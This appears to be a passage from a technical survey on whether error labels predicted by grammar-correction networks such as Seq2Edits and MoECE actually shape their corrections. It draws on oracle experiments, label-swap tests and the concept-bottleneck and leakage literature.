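The system built by Matiddi and colleagues shows that a network can learn to label corrections without learning to make them. They had a large language model, GPT-5.4, label the edits in about 1.7 million pairs of sentences, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce those labels. The small network reads a sentence with the edits already marked, such as "dont=>don't", and picks a label for each edit, whatever its source. A network's skill at labelling corrections is therefore weak evidence that its labels reflect how it made them.

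If Seq2Edits always predicted the label that ERRANT would give to its correction, its label would also equal f(X, Y) and would add no information about the network for a reader who had both sentences. The label might still influence the choice of word, but the reader couldn't learn this from the label. A predicted label can add information only where it differs from ERRANT's, which happens fairly often in practice, but the usual accuracy scoring counts those differences as mistakes.

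### Labels and the learner's gap in knowledge

In language teaching, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* that a label such as "Missing Preposition" identifies the surface error but not the gap in knowledge behind it. The learner may not know a particular phrasal verb, or may not understand how prepositional phrases work, and a teacher would explain the two gaps differently.

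Their own scheme has 81 labels in six groups, including "Vocabulary" and "Grammar". Teachers would recognise label names such as "Phrasal Verbs" and "Perfect" from textbook indexes. Annotators also judge whether an error breaks a general rule or concerns a single expression, and they write a comment for the learner. They mark the words that the comment is about, which can include words outside the edit. In "We put down the fire", only "down" is wrong, but the annotator marks "put down" because the learner needs to know the whole verb.

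Two of the researchers, both with experience of teaching English, tested the scheme on 456 learner errors in three batches. After each of the first two batches they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. The share of cases in which their annotations matched exactly rose each time:

| Annotation | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error label | 63.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
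| Words that the comment is about | 18.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| General rule or single expression | 70.2% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| Direct correction or hint | 62.3% | 70.2% | 80.3% |

By the last batch, the annotators who had helped to design the scheme still chose different error labels in almost a quarter of cases, and other annotators might agree less. Some disagreement is expected because the annotators had to use a learner's writing to infer what she didn't know. The calculation about the corrector applies here too, with M standing for the learner's knowledge. A teacher has experience of other learners, which ERRANT's rules lack, but she can't tell from one missing preposition whether this learner has misunderstood a rule or forgotten a phrase.

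Coyne and colleagues then tested whether labels improve feedback. They gave GPT-4o, a large language model, 197 learner errors with their corrections and had it comment on each one. In three conditions, the model also received a label, which came from the new scheme, from ERRANT, or from EXPECT, the collection that supplied the sentences. In another, it received no label. A further system used the new label to find a set of prewritten templates, and the model chose one and filled it in. Four teachers, each with at least seven years' experience, rated the comments without knowing where they came from.

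| Source of the comment | Factually correct | Overall quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 97.2% | 4.449 |
| Model with label from the new scheme | 97.0% | 4.487 |
| Model with ERRANT label | 96.7% | 4.475 |
| Model with EXPECT label | 97.5% | 4.500 |
| Model without label | 97.0% | 4.495 |
| Model with templates | 92.1% | 4.184 |

The labels made almost no difference to overall quality, which varied by only 0.025 points across the four conditions in which the model wrote freely. Comments written without a label ranked second. This would be expected if the model could infer the kind of error from the faulty text and the correction, both of which it had. Coyne and colleagues leave open whether the schemes were equally informative or the model made little use of the labels. The ratings were also close to the maximum, so a better label had little room to improve them.

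The label had more effect in the template system, where it limited what the comment could say. About 23% of the test errors had no suitable template, and in most of those cases the model filled in an unsuitable one instead of leaving the comment out. Those comments scored 2.88 on average, compared with 4.40 when the model chose the right template. The template system gave a hint instead of the answer in 40% of its comments, close to the human annotators' 41%, while the freely written comments contained hints at most 3% of the time, with or without labels.

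The experiment tested labels under favourable conditions, because human annotators had already located each error and supplied the labels for the new scheme. It measured what teachers thought of the comments, and no students took part.

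## How a model predicts a label with each edit, and what the label changes

Seq2Edits predicts the label VERB:SVA before the correction "dreams", so the label can influence the correction. The strength of that influence depends on how the parts of the network connect and what they learned in training.

### Three predictions for each edit

The network that Stahlberg and Kumar built makes three predictions for each edit: the label t, the position p in the source where the edit ends, and the replacement r. The probability of the nth edit is the product of the three:

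P(tₙ, pₙ, rₙ | E, x) = P(tₙ | E, x) × P(pₙ | tₙ, E, x) × P(rₙ | tₙ, pₙ, E, x)

Here x is the source sentence and E is all the earlier edits. For the fourth triple of the running example, the network computes the probability of the label VERB:SVA, then the probability that the edit ends at position 6 given that label, and finally the probability of "dreams" given both the label and the end position.

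This order is a design choice. The rules of probability also allow a network to predict the replacement first and the label last, but then the label could not affect the replacement.

The choice of word can help decide which label the user sees, because a search procedure keeps several partial lists of edits, usually four, and returns the one with the best total score. In an example with invented numbers, the network gives VERB:SVA a probability of 0.5 at "dream" and VERB:TENSE a probability of 0.4. It then gives "dreams" 0.6 after VERB:SVA, and "dreamed" 0.9 after VERB:TENSE. If the positions are equally likely, the tense edit scores higher, by 0.36 to 0.30, although the agreement label initially had the higher probability.

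For grammatical error correction, Stahlberg and Kumar also ran the search two to four times when they tuned the system, each time on the previous run's output. A change made in the first run becomes ordinary source text in the second, and the network usually copies it under the label SELF. A program that shows labels to users would therefore have to collect them from every run.

### The path around the label

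The network's six-layer encoder first turns each piece of the source sentence into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. A decoder then produces the edits. It has two stacks, A and B, each with three layers in the smaller version and four in the larger.

At each step, part A receives the label and replacement of the previous edit, along with the encoder's vector for the position where that edit ended. From the output of part A, the network predicts the new label, choosing from 28 possibilities. It then predicts the end position with a pointer network, a component that selects an item from the input instead of a word from a vocabulary. The pointer network turns the decoder's current state into a query vector q and each encoder vector into a key vector k, and compares them:

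P(pₙ = i) = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

In this formula, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are attention weights, and researchers have disputed how useful such weights are as explanations. Here the weights are the prediction itself, so a weight of 0.9 on position 6 means the network gives a probability of 0.9 to ending the edit there, but it doesn't explain why.

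Part B predicts the replacement. It receives the label, represented by six numbers, and the encoder's vector for the end position. Six numbers are enough to distinguish 28 labels, so the small size need not stop part B from using the label.

Residual connections also link part A to part B. They add a layer's input to its output, which lets information pass around the layer. Stahlberg and Kumar included them to make learning easier, but the connections also let information bypass the label. If part A has encoded that "he" is singular, or that "still dreams of" is a common phrase, part B can receive that information directly and predict "dreams" without using VERB:SVA. The label and the word could then agree because both depend on part A, even if neither affects the other.

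Training doesn't rule this out. It adjusts the network to reduce the sum of three penalties for each edit, where the star marks the value in the training data:

loss = −log P(t*) − log P(p*) − log P(r*)

Stahlberg and Kumar tried giving the three penalties different weights and saw no improvement. None of the penalties requires part B to use the label, but using it would reduce the third. In training, networks of this type normally receive the correct earlier values instead of their own predictions, and ERRANT computed the correct label from the annotator's correction. VERB:TENSE on "dream" would therefore be a strong hint that the answer is "dreamed".

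### Scores with and without labels

To measure the benefit of labels, Stahlberg and Kumar trained versions of the network that had neither the label layer nor its penalty. They compared F0.5 on a standard set of development sentences:

| Network | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no pre-training | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Large, pre-trained | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Large, pre-trained, tuned search settings | 46.5 | 48.0 |

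The labels helped in all three comparisons. The largest gain, 2.7 points, came mostly from precision, which rose from 50.1 to 53.7. Tuning the search reduced this gain to 1.5 points, and no figures are given for how much scores vary between training runs, so the gain's true size is uncertain.

A gain like this doesn't show that part B uses the content of the label. Learning to predict labels may have improved part A, which would help part B through the bypass. The label also changes how the network decides to copy text. With labels, the network chooses between SELF and 27 alternatives, whereas without them SELF is one of about 32,000 replacements. A version that learned to predict labels but didn't pass them to part B would help to separate these possibilities, but Stahlberg and Kumar don't report one.

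Stahlberg and Kumar's results on other tasks suggest that the content of the labels matters. For simplifying text, the only labels were "copy", "don't copy" and "end". Adding them raised the score by 1.5 points with the standard search settings and lowered it by 0.9 with tuned ones. For writing out numbers as a speaker would read them, the labels named types of expression, such as dates and ordinal numbers, and reduced the share of sentences with an error from 1.40% to 1.36% in English and from 4.13% to 3.95% in Russian. Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that labels are especially effective when they are more than trivial. But when the network joined two sentences into one, its 15 labels made almost no difference, even though most of them described different ways of connecting the sentences.

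### Supplying the correct labels

In an oracle experiment, researchers replace one of a model's intermediate predictions with the correct value and measure how much the output improves. Stahlberg and Kumar did this for the labels, the end positions and both together. The network could repeat a label from the reference correction, so they did not fix the number of edits in advance.

| Correct values supplied | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
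|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Labels | 58.6 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| End positions | 64.9 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Labels and end positions | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

This is better evidence of influence than the comparison with unlabelled networks, because it changes the labels without retraining the network. It doesn't show which part of the label matters. Stahlberg and Kumar suspect that much of the gain comes from clearing up confusion between SELF and all the other labels, that is, from knowing where to edit. The correct labels for the running example begin SELF, PUNCT, SELF, VERB:SVA, which shows that the sentence contains a punctuation error and, later, an agreement error. The scores fit this suspicion, since correct labels raised recall by 17.3 points but precision by only 3.4, so they mainly helped the network correct more of the errors.

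Even when the model was given every label and position, more than a quarter of its edits did not match the annotators'. Some may have been acceptable alternatives, but the result also shows that an error type and a location often leave more than one possible word.

In *Multi-Class Grammatical Error Detection for Correction* (2021), Yuan, Taslimipoor and colleagues separated the location of an error from its type. Their corrector rewrites whole sentences and has a second encoder that reads a label for each source word. They varied how detailed the labels were and compared correct labels with another network's predictions. Without labels, the corrector's F0.5 was 49.80.

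| Labels for each word | Predicted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 52.20 | 63.68 |
| Correct, missing, unnecessary or replacement | 52.84 | 67.86 |
| 25 classes, based on ERRANT's main types | 51.78 | 68.36 |
| 55 classes, based on types with prefixes | 51.52 | 70.24 |

Marking the faulty words, without saying what was wrong with them, accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from the 55 classes. The remaining 6.56 points came from information about the kind of error, and the three simple operations provided most of that information. When the labels were predicted, more detail eventually hurt performance, probably because the finer labels were less reliable. The proportions may differ for Seq2Edits, which has a different design, but the result supports the suspicion that location matters most. *RoLegalGEC* (2026) defines a similar task for Romanian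 legal texts, in which a corrector reads the faulty text along with error labels from a set of 20.

The label SELF certainly affects the output of Seq2Edits, since it triggers the copying of source text. Stahlberg and Kumar also added a shortcut that fills in SELF as the replacement, so the network doesn't have to predict one. On sentences by native speakers, the network processed 1.24 sentences per second without labels and 1.03 with them, because each label is an extra prediction. This shortcut and a similar one for the end of the sentence raised the speed to 1.34. If the network wrongly predicts SELF at "dream", the word stays as it is, even if part B would have predicted a different replacement. It is still unclear whether the output is affected by the label being VERB:SVA rather than, say, VERB:TENSE.

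### Making the network produce a chosen error

The best evidence that the type itself can steer a network of this design comes from the reverse task, putting a chosen type of error into a clean sentence. *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, by the designers of Seq2Edits, describes two ways to impose the label. The first puts the label in front of the sentence, as part of the input. The second restricts the search to lists of edits that contain the chosen label. The restricted search is more informative here because it leaves the input alone and changes the network's own label prediction.

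The 25 error labels produced 22 different sentences from "There were a lot of sheep". VERB:SVA gave "There was a lot of sheep", VERB:TENSE gave "There are a lot of sheep" and PREP gave "There were a lot sheep". MORPH, NOUN:INFL, SPELL and VERB:INFL all gave "There were a lot of sheeps". The chosen label doesn't control every change in the sentence. In an example about "the British summertime", choosing VERB changed "introduced" to "invented" but also removed "The" from the start.

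Correctors trained on errors made without labels scored 40.5. Those trained on errors made with the restricted search scored from 42.7 to 48.0, and the highest score was close to the 50.4 of a corrector trained on real learners' errors. Labels didn't have this benefit in an ordinary sequence model. Correctors trained on its errors scored 42.4 when it had no labels and at most 39.4 when it read a label before each sentence. The paper attributes the difference to label prediction being built into Seq2Edits.

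The control sometimes fails. In large experiments, the restricted search often broke down when the label didn't suit the sentence. It could also choose an edit too early. In "He owns a large bike with tiny wheels", for example, it could change "large" to "wide" and then have to find a place for an agreement error after it had passed the subject and verb. Stahlberg and Kumar (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Low-resource Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, used a large language model for German, Spanish, Romanian and Russian, and warn that it doesn't always produce the requested error. Some requests are impossible, such as a conjunction error in a sentence with no conjunction. An Arabic system in *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) addresses this by first predicting which error types could occur in a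 clean sentence. A second model then receives the sentence and one of those labels.

These results show that Seq2Edits can learn to follow a label, but they probably overstate how closely it follows one when correcting errors. A network that introduces errors needs the label because there are dozens of ways to make a correct sentence wrong. There are usually fewer ways to correct a faulty sentence. In "he still dream", the source words already make "dreams" likely, and part B can learn this through the bypass. The label should matter most where several corrections are plausible, such as "dreams" and "dreamed".

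### How accurate the labels are

Stahlberg and Kumar compared the correction network's labels with the reference labels and found a precision of 67.9, a recall of 25.8 and an F0.5 of 51.2. A label counted as correct only if the network had also found the right stretch of text. When they gave the network the correct end positions, precision rose to 94.7, recall to 52.4 and F0.5 to 81.5.

The last set of figures implies that the network proposed about 55 of every 100 edits in the reference and labelled about 52 of those 55 correctly. Most of its remaining failures were therefore errors it left alone rather than misclassified. When it does change a known stretch of text, the network predicts ERRANT's category well.

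For comparison, they trained LaserTagger, which Malmi, Krause and colleagues had introduced in *Encode, Tag, Realize* (2019), to predict ERRANT's labels. It scored 48.8, slightly below Seq2Edits, but its recall was higher (33.7), and it would have scored higher overall if precision and recall had been weighted equally. The comparison was also uneven because LaserTagger was trained on only about 30,000 sentences of correction data and kept its default settings.

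All of these scores measure agreement with labels for the annotators' corrections. They don't measure agreement with the network's reasons, or even with its own edits. Suppose an annotator changed "he still dream" to "he still dreamed", so that the reference label is VERB:TENSE:

| Network's label and word | Matches the reference label? | Describes the network's own edit? |
|---|---|---|
| VERB:SVA, "dreams" | No | Yes |
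| VERB:TENSE, "dreams" | Yes | No |

The second output would get credit on the accuracy score, although it would give the user a wrong description of the change in front of her.

### Clock times labelled as dates

A label can also be incorrect when the edit is right. In one of Stahlberg and Kumar's examples, the task was to write out "Service operates from the Courthouse at 1030 am and 1230 pm" as a speaker would read it. An ordinary sequence model wrote "1030" as "one thousand thirty". Seq2Edits correctly produced "ten thirty" and "twelve thirty", but labelled both DATE, although TIME was available.

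Stahlberg and Kumar write that the network produced a time expression "as it predicted the DATE tag". In another of their examples, it labelled "November 1991" as DATE and wrote the year as "nineteen ninety one". Perhaps DATE works inside the network as a signal to read four digits in pairs. The label would then be a cause of the correct reading, even though its name would mislead anyone who took it to mean that 1030 was a date. But this is a guess from a few outputs, and the network may equally have used "am" and "pm" to choose the right words through the bypass, without using the label.

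DATE might not count as an error in the scoring here. According to LINGUIST List's *Text Normalization Training Data Available*, the categories and correct readings in this data come from Kestrel, a Google program that prepares text for speech. If Kestrel treats strings like "1030" as dates, DATE was the correct prediction by the standard the network learned from.

The evidence that the labels for numbers matter in general is stronger. When Stahlberg and Kumar supplied the correct labels, the share of English sentences with an error fell from 1.36% to 0.36%, but in Russian it fell only from 3.95% to 3.63%. They suggest that the difficulty in Russian is choosing the replacement, because a number word needs the right grammatical ending for its context. Knowing that 93 is a cardinal number nearly determines how to read it in English but leaves several possible forms in Russian.

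### Changing the label and watching the edit

A more direct test would be to change one label and see whether the replacement changes. The Seq2Edits paper doesn't report this test, but anyone with a working copy of the network could run it. In the running example, the tester would keep the source sentence, the first three edits and end position 6, change the label from VERB:SVA to VERB:TENSE, and run part B again. If part B now produced "dreamed", the label would have caused the change. If it still produced "dreams", the other information reaching part B would have outweighed the label, at least in this case.

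The most probable word may stay the same even when the label has some effect, so it is better to compare probabilities:

D = log P("dreams" | VERB:SVA, 6, E, x) − log P("dreams" | VERB:TENSE, 6, E, x)

A value of D close to zero means that swapping these two labels makes little difference to "dreams". A large positive value means that VERB:SVA strongly favours the word. Averaging D over many edits would show for which edit types and kinds of sentence the label matters.

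The choice of new label matters. NOUN:NUM would be useless here, because making "dream" plural also gives "dreams". SELF would stop the edit for the reason already explained. A label such as PUNCT fits the verb so badly that the pairing would be rare or absent in part B's training data, so a strange result would reveal little about how part B normally works. If the tester lets the network predict the end position again instead of fixing it, the new label may also affect the replacement indirectly, by changing which words the edit covers. This is a real effect of the label, but it is different from the label's direct effect on the replacement.

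### Comparing the label with the finished edit

The other test checks whether the label describes what the network did. The tester runs ERRANT on the source sentence and the network's own output, then compares its labels with the predicted ones. In the example with "dreamed", this test would accept VERB:SVA for "dreams" and reject VERB:TENSE, the reverse of how the published accuracy score treats them. ERRANT itself would cause some mismatches, because it can misclassify an edit or split it differently from the network.

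Yuan and colleagues used a similar comparison to choose between corrections. Their corrector proposed ten versions of each sentence, and ERRANT labelled the edits in each. They chose the version whose labels differed least from the labels a separate error-detection network had predicted for the original sentence. With 55 classes, this raised F0.5 from 49.80 to 54.35, even though the method ignored the corrector's own scores. A mismatch between predicted and actual labels is therefore a useful warning that a correction may be wrong, but it isn't evidence about the corrector's reasons, because the predicted labels came from another network.

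The same limit applies when one network produces both. It could pass the consistency test perfectly and never use its labels, as a skilled imitator of ERRANT would. Equally, it could depend heavily on a label that fails the test, as may have happened with DATE. The two tests measure different things, and a label can do well on either one alone:

| | Swapping the label changes the edit | Swapping the label changes nothing |
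|---|---|---|
| **Label matches the finished edit** | The label describes the edit and helps to produce it | The label describes the edit but has no detectable effect on it |
| **Label doesn't match** | The label works as a signal, but its name is misleading | The label is neither a description nor a detectable cause |

The published experiments don't establish how often each combination occurs in Seq2Edits.

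### When the label is one cause among several

The label is probably a partial cause of the network's corrections. Its influence is certain for SELF. For error types, the reverse task provides good evidence of influence. Error types plausibly influence correction too, but nobody has measured their effect separately from that of knowing where the errors are.

If the label influences the edit, a user could reject VERB:TENSE, ask for VERB:SVA and expect a different word. A developer who found that many bad edits had followed a wrong label would know that part of the problem arose before part B. Both would first need the swap test to confirm the influence, because a label that merely accompanies an edit looks the same on the screen as one that influences it.

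The label is only a partial cause, so it also leaves most of the choice unexplained. A label chosen from 28 conveys at most log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits of information, while choosing among 32,000 word pieces can take up to about 15 bits. VERB:SVA can narrow the choice to verb forms that agree with the subject, but to choose "dreams" over "is" or "has", part B needs information from the encoder and part A that the label doesn't record.

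The label also doesn't show why the network predicted it. Even if the swap test showed that "dreams" depended strongly on VERB:SVA, part A might have predicted that label from a common phrase rather than the subject. Swapping labels couldn't reveal this, because part A makes its prediction before there is a label to swap. The tester would have to change the sentence's subject and see whether the label changes too.

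## Networks built so that the label shapes the computation

Seq2Edits predicts the label before the replacement word, but information can also reach the word without passing through the label. Other designers have tried to tie the label and the word more closely together, either by organising the network's internal parts around error types or by letting only quantities that humans have named reach the output.

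### One vector, two outputs

Qorib and colleagues call their corrector MoECE, for "Mixture of Error Correction Experts". The experts are its seven specialised sub-networks. The researchers started from T5, a pre-trained language model, and added experts to every decoder block except the first. In each of these blocks, the router picks the experts for the current token.

The router turns the token's vector x into a hidden vector h of 384 numbers, then computes two sets of probabilities from h:

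h = W₁x + b₁

error type: p = softmax(W₂h + b₂)

expert: g = softmax(W₃h + b₃)

Training sets W and b, and the error type p doesn't appear in the formula for g. If a developer changed the predicted type from VERB:SVA to PUNCT by hand, the router would still pick the same experts and the corrected sentence would stay the same. In Seq2Edits, the same change could alter the word. So MoECE's label has less direct influence on the correction, even though error types seem more central to its design.

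Training creates the link between error type and expert. The penalty for wrong types pushes h to carry information about the type, and the choice of expert depends on the same h. But the two outputs can use different parts of h. ERRANT has at most 55 labels, plus one for "no error", so the type depends on at most 56 combinations of h's 384 numbers. A change in h that doesn't affect those combinations could move a token to another expert without changing its label.

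The experts also do only part of the work. Each block adds their output to the token's own vector and to the output of a shared layer that processes every token:

block output = x + shared(x) + experts(x)

Qorib and colleagues included the shared layer to learn general skills while the experts learned particular kinds of error. The model scored lower without that layer. An expert also processes one token's vector at a time, so it can't use "he" directly to choose between "dream" and "dreams". Attention, the part of the network that passes information between words, must already have added the necessary information about the subject to that vector.

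### How specialised the experts are

Qorib and colleagues don't say whether the 92.5% accuracy of MoECE's router in predicting error types counts tokens without errors. *The CUED's Grammatical Error Correction Systems for BEA-2019* (2019) gives 9.86 corrections per 100 words for the same development sentences, so a router that always predicted "no error" would be right on roughly 90% of words. If the 92.5% includes error-free tokens, MoECE's router made only about a quarter fewer mistakes than that router would. If it covers only the errors, MoECE's router predicts their types very accurately.

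Each expert's accuracy on each type of error provides better evidence. On punctuation, the best expert was right 83.7% of the time and the worst 33.3%, and the two experts that the router favoured were also the two most accurate. Qorib and colleagues also measured the correlation between the router's preference for an expert and that expert's accuracy. The median for the seven most common error types was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

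These figures suggest real but loose specialisation. A correlation across only seven experts is imprecise, and a single value of 0.66 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Qorib and colleagues don't report how many tokens each accuracy figure is based on, and the figure for an expert that rarely receives punctuation errors may be based on only a few. Sending tokens to the wrong experts on purpose would be more informative. If the punctuation experts produced "dreams" just as reliably, the specialisation would matter little for this correction. Qorib and colleagues suggest that developers could modify or remove individual experts, but they don't report trying it.

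### Correcting without the human categories

Qorib and colleagues also trained versions without the error-type penalty. They used two kinds of router. GShard can send a token to two experts, while SwitchTransformer sends it to one. The table gives the average F0.5 over four test sets.

| Network | Trained with error types | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with no experts | – | 49.97 |
| MoECE, GShard router | 51.25 | 51.22 |
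| MoECE, SwitchTransformer router | 51.24 | 50.49 |

With the GShard router, adding experts improved the score by about 1.3 points, and the error types contributed almost none of that. The network can therefore correct well without ERRANT's categories. The types improved the SwitchTransformer version's score by 0.75 points, but Qorib and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

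Organising the network around familiar categories did not make its corrections worse, which is good news for designers. But the same result means that good corrections are not evidence that a network uses those categories internally.

### Computing the output from concepts alone

A concept bottleneck model is meant to have no path around its labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a network in two parts. The first part, g, predicts a set of human-named concepts ĉ from the input x. The second part, f, computes the output ŷ from those concepts and nothing else:

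ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

In one application, g takes a knee x-ray and estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part, f, then grades the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that number, and f will compute a new grade. In a simulation, supplying the true values of two features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

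An invented example shows how this could work for grammar. Suppose g predicts two concepts for a verb: s, that its subject is third-person singular, and t, that it should be in the present tense. Then f decides whether the verb should end in "-s":

score = 4s + 3t − 5

P("-s") = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For "he still dream", g outputs s = 1 and t = 1. The score is 2 and the probability of "-s" is 0.88. If a user changes s to 0, the score falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. The phrase "still dreams of" can affect the ending only by changing s or t. So it would be correct to say that the network added "-s" because it had classed the subject as singular.

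That statement describes f but not g. Koh and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs suggests that g can rely on irrelevant cues. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified about 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, so predicting concepts first helped somewhat. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs. The models had probably learned to infer features such as wing colour partly from the backgrounds.

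How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on the task. On x-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. On the original bird photographs, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained its two parts together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. Radiologists grade arthritis by those same ten features, whereas the 112 bird concepts may not include everything that distinguishes 200 species.

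### How concepts leak

Concept values are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. In the grammar example, g might output s = 0.99 when the sentence contains "still dream" and s = 0.91 for other singular subjects. A reader would take both to mean "singular", but f could learn to treat them differently. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that the predicted probability of a concept can carry information beyond the concept itself. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both was always "no". A second network then had to tell from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Guessing would be right about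 half the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the first network's boundary for 4s, and this distance differs from digit to digit.

The first network in this experiment was trained without information about odd and even numbers, so training the parts separately doesn't prevent leakage. Adding an unnamed value to capture missing information didn't prevent it either. That value didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named concepts.

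A more basic problem in some models is that the internal representation used to predict a concept can hold more than the concept's name suggests. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this problem in models that read each concept from a dedicated representation, which the rest of the network also uses. MoECE's hidden vector h is similar, since the model derives both the error type and the choice of expert from it.

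### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the probabilities ĉ provide about the output y once the yes-or-no concepts c are known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

As before, H is uncertainty and I is the reduction in it. In the digit experiment, c is always "no", so any information ĉ gives about whether a digit is odd or even is leakage.

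Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept separately, by comparing what the predicted and true concepts reveal about the output:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do. Parisini and colleagues also test for leakage by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. If f relied on leaked information, its accuracy drops, because the true values don't contain that information.

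In one comparison, two models both scored 1.000 for accuracy on the concepts and 1.000 on the task. When given the true concepts, one was as accurate as a freshly trained f would be, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Concept accuracy did not reveal this difference, and the accuracy of edit labels has the same limitation, since a network could match ERRANT perfectly while its label also carried information beyond the meaning of its name.

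Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the small differences between probabilities. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, models with rounded concepts and separately trained parts had leakage scores close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot about the images. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of inputs, whatever the concepts are named.

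### Bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the method to text. Their classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, with 94.1% against 94.6% on film reviews and 98.1% against 97.8% on Yelp reviews. When they disabled the concept "overpriced", the predicted label for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. Another model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price.

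However, some of this accuracy may come from leakage. When preparing the training data, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. A favourable review that mentioned high prices would therefore get zero for "overpriced", and the concept would come to mean something like "overpriced, in a negative review". This step raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1% by putting information about the answer into the concepts.

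Writing text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues added unnamed values alongside the concepts, which created a bypass like the one in Seq2Edits. To stop the bypass from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to guess the concept from the unnamed values, while training those values to make it fail. They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the model wrote text that matched that concept.

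| Data | Success without the repair | Success with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% |
| News | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 21% | 76% |

The repair hardly changed how accurately the models recognised concepts. On the encyclopedia topics, accuracy was 99.3% without the repair and 99.2% with it. A model can therefore name the topic almost perfectly and still not use that name when it generates text. Another language model judged the repaired models' text slightly less natural on three of the datasets and much less natural on the film reviews. Seq2Edits could be given the same repair by training the connections that bypass the label so that the label can't be predicted from them.

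In 2026 the company Guide Labs built a bottleneck into a general language model, Steerling-8B, from the start of its training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that it uses over 33,000 concepts. Its score for each possible next word is an exact sum of one contribution per concept, φ, plus a remainder ρ that no concept explains:

score(word) = φ₁(word) + φ₂(word) + … + ρ(word)

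The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2–16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable, and these are useful for judging edit labels too:

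- The named value is part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation correctly predicts what changing the value will do.
- The change resembles conditions the model met in training.
- The name accurately describes what the value encodes.
- The named values account for a stated share of the output.

MoECE's predicted error type fails the first condition because nothing later in the network uses it. The label DATE, which Seq2Edits put on clock times, may meet the first condition but fail the fourth. Leakage also violates the fourth condition, as when a value named "sports" also encodes gender. Sun and colleagues' steering test may not fully meet the third condition, since they set the chosen concept to 100 and all the others to 0. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that a person can understand the whole network, even if the model meets all five conditions.

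The layers in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learn their own concepts instead of starting from a human list, as some other recent designs do, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each concept means. Correcting a concept by hand can also have less effect than a user expects. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that standard bottlenecks treat concepts as independent once the image is given. If a user tells such a model that a bird's wing is black, its estimate of the tail colour doesn't change.

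### A case for leaving the bypass open

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck discards whatever they leave out. A strict model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

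A bypass can stop a model from responding to corrections to its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a training penalty for wrong answers when the concepts were set to their true values. With the penalty, the model responded to corrections and relied on concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted values, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

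Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a strict model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong about f, the second half of the network. When a strict model misidentifies a bird, its concept values fully explain what f did, even if they describe the bird poorly. With a bypass of 500 unnamed values, part of the reason may be hidden from the user. People who mainly want correct answers and some control should probably prefer the model with the bypass. An auditor who needs to know what an answer was based on has a reason to accept the less accurate strict model.

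### The three designs compared

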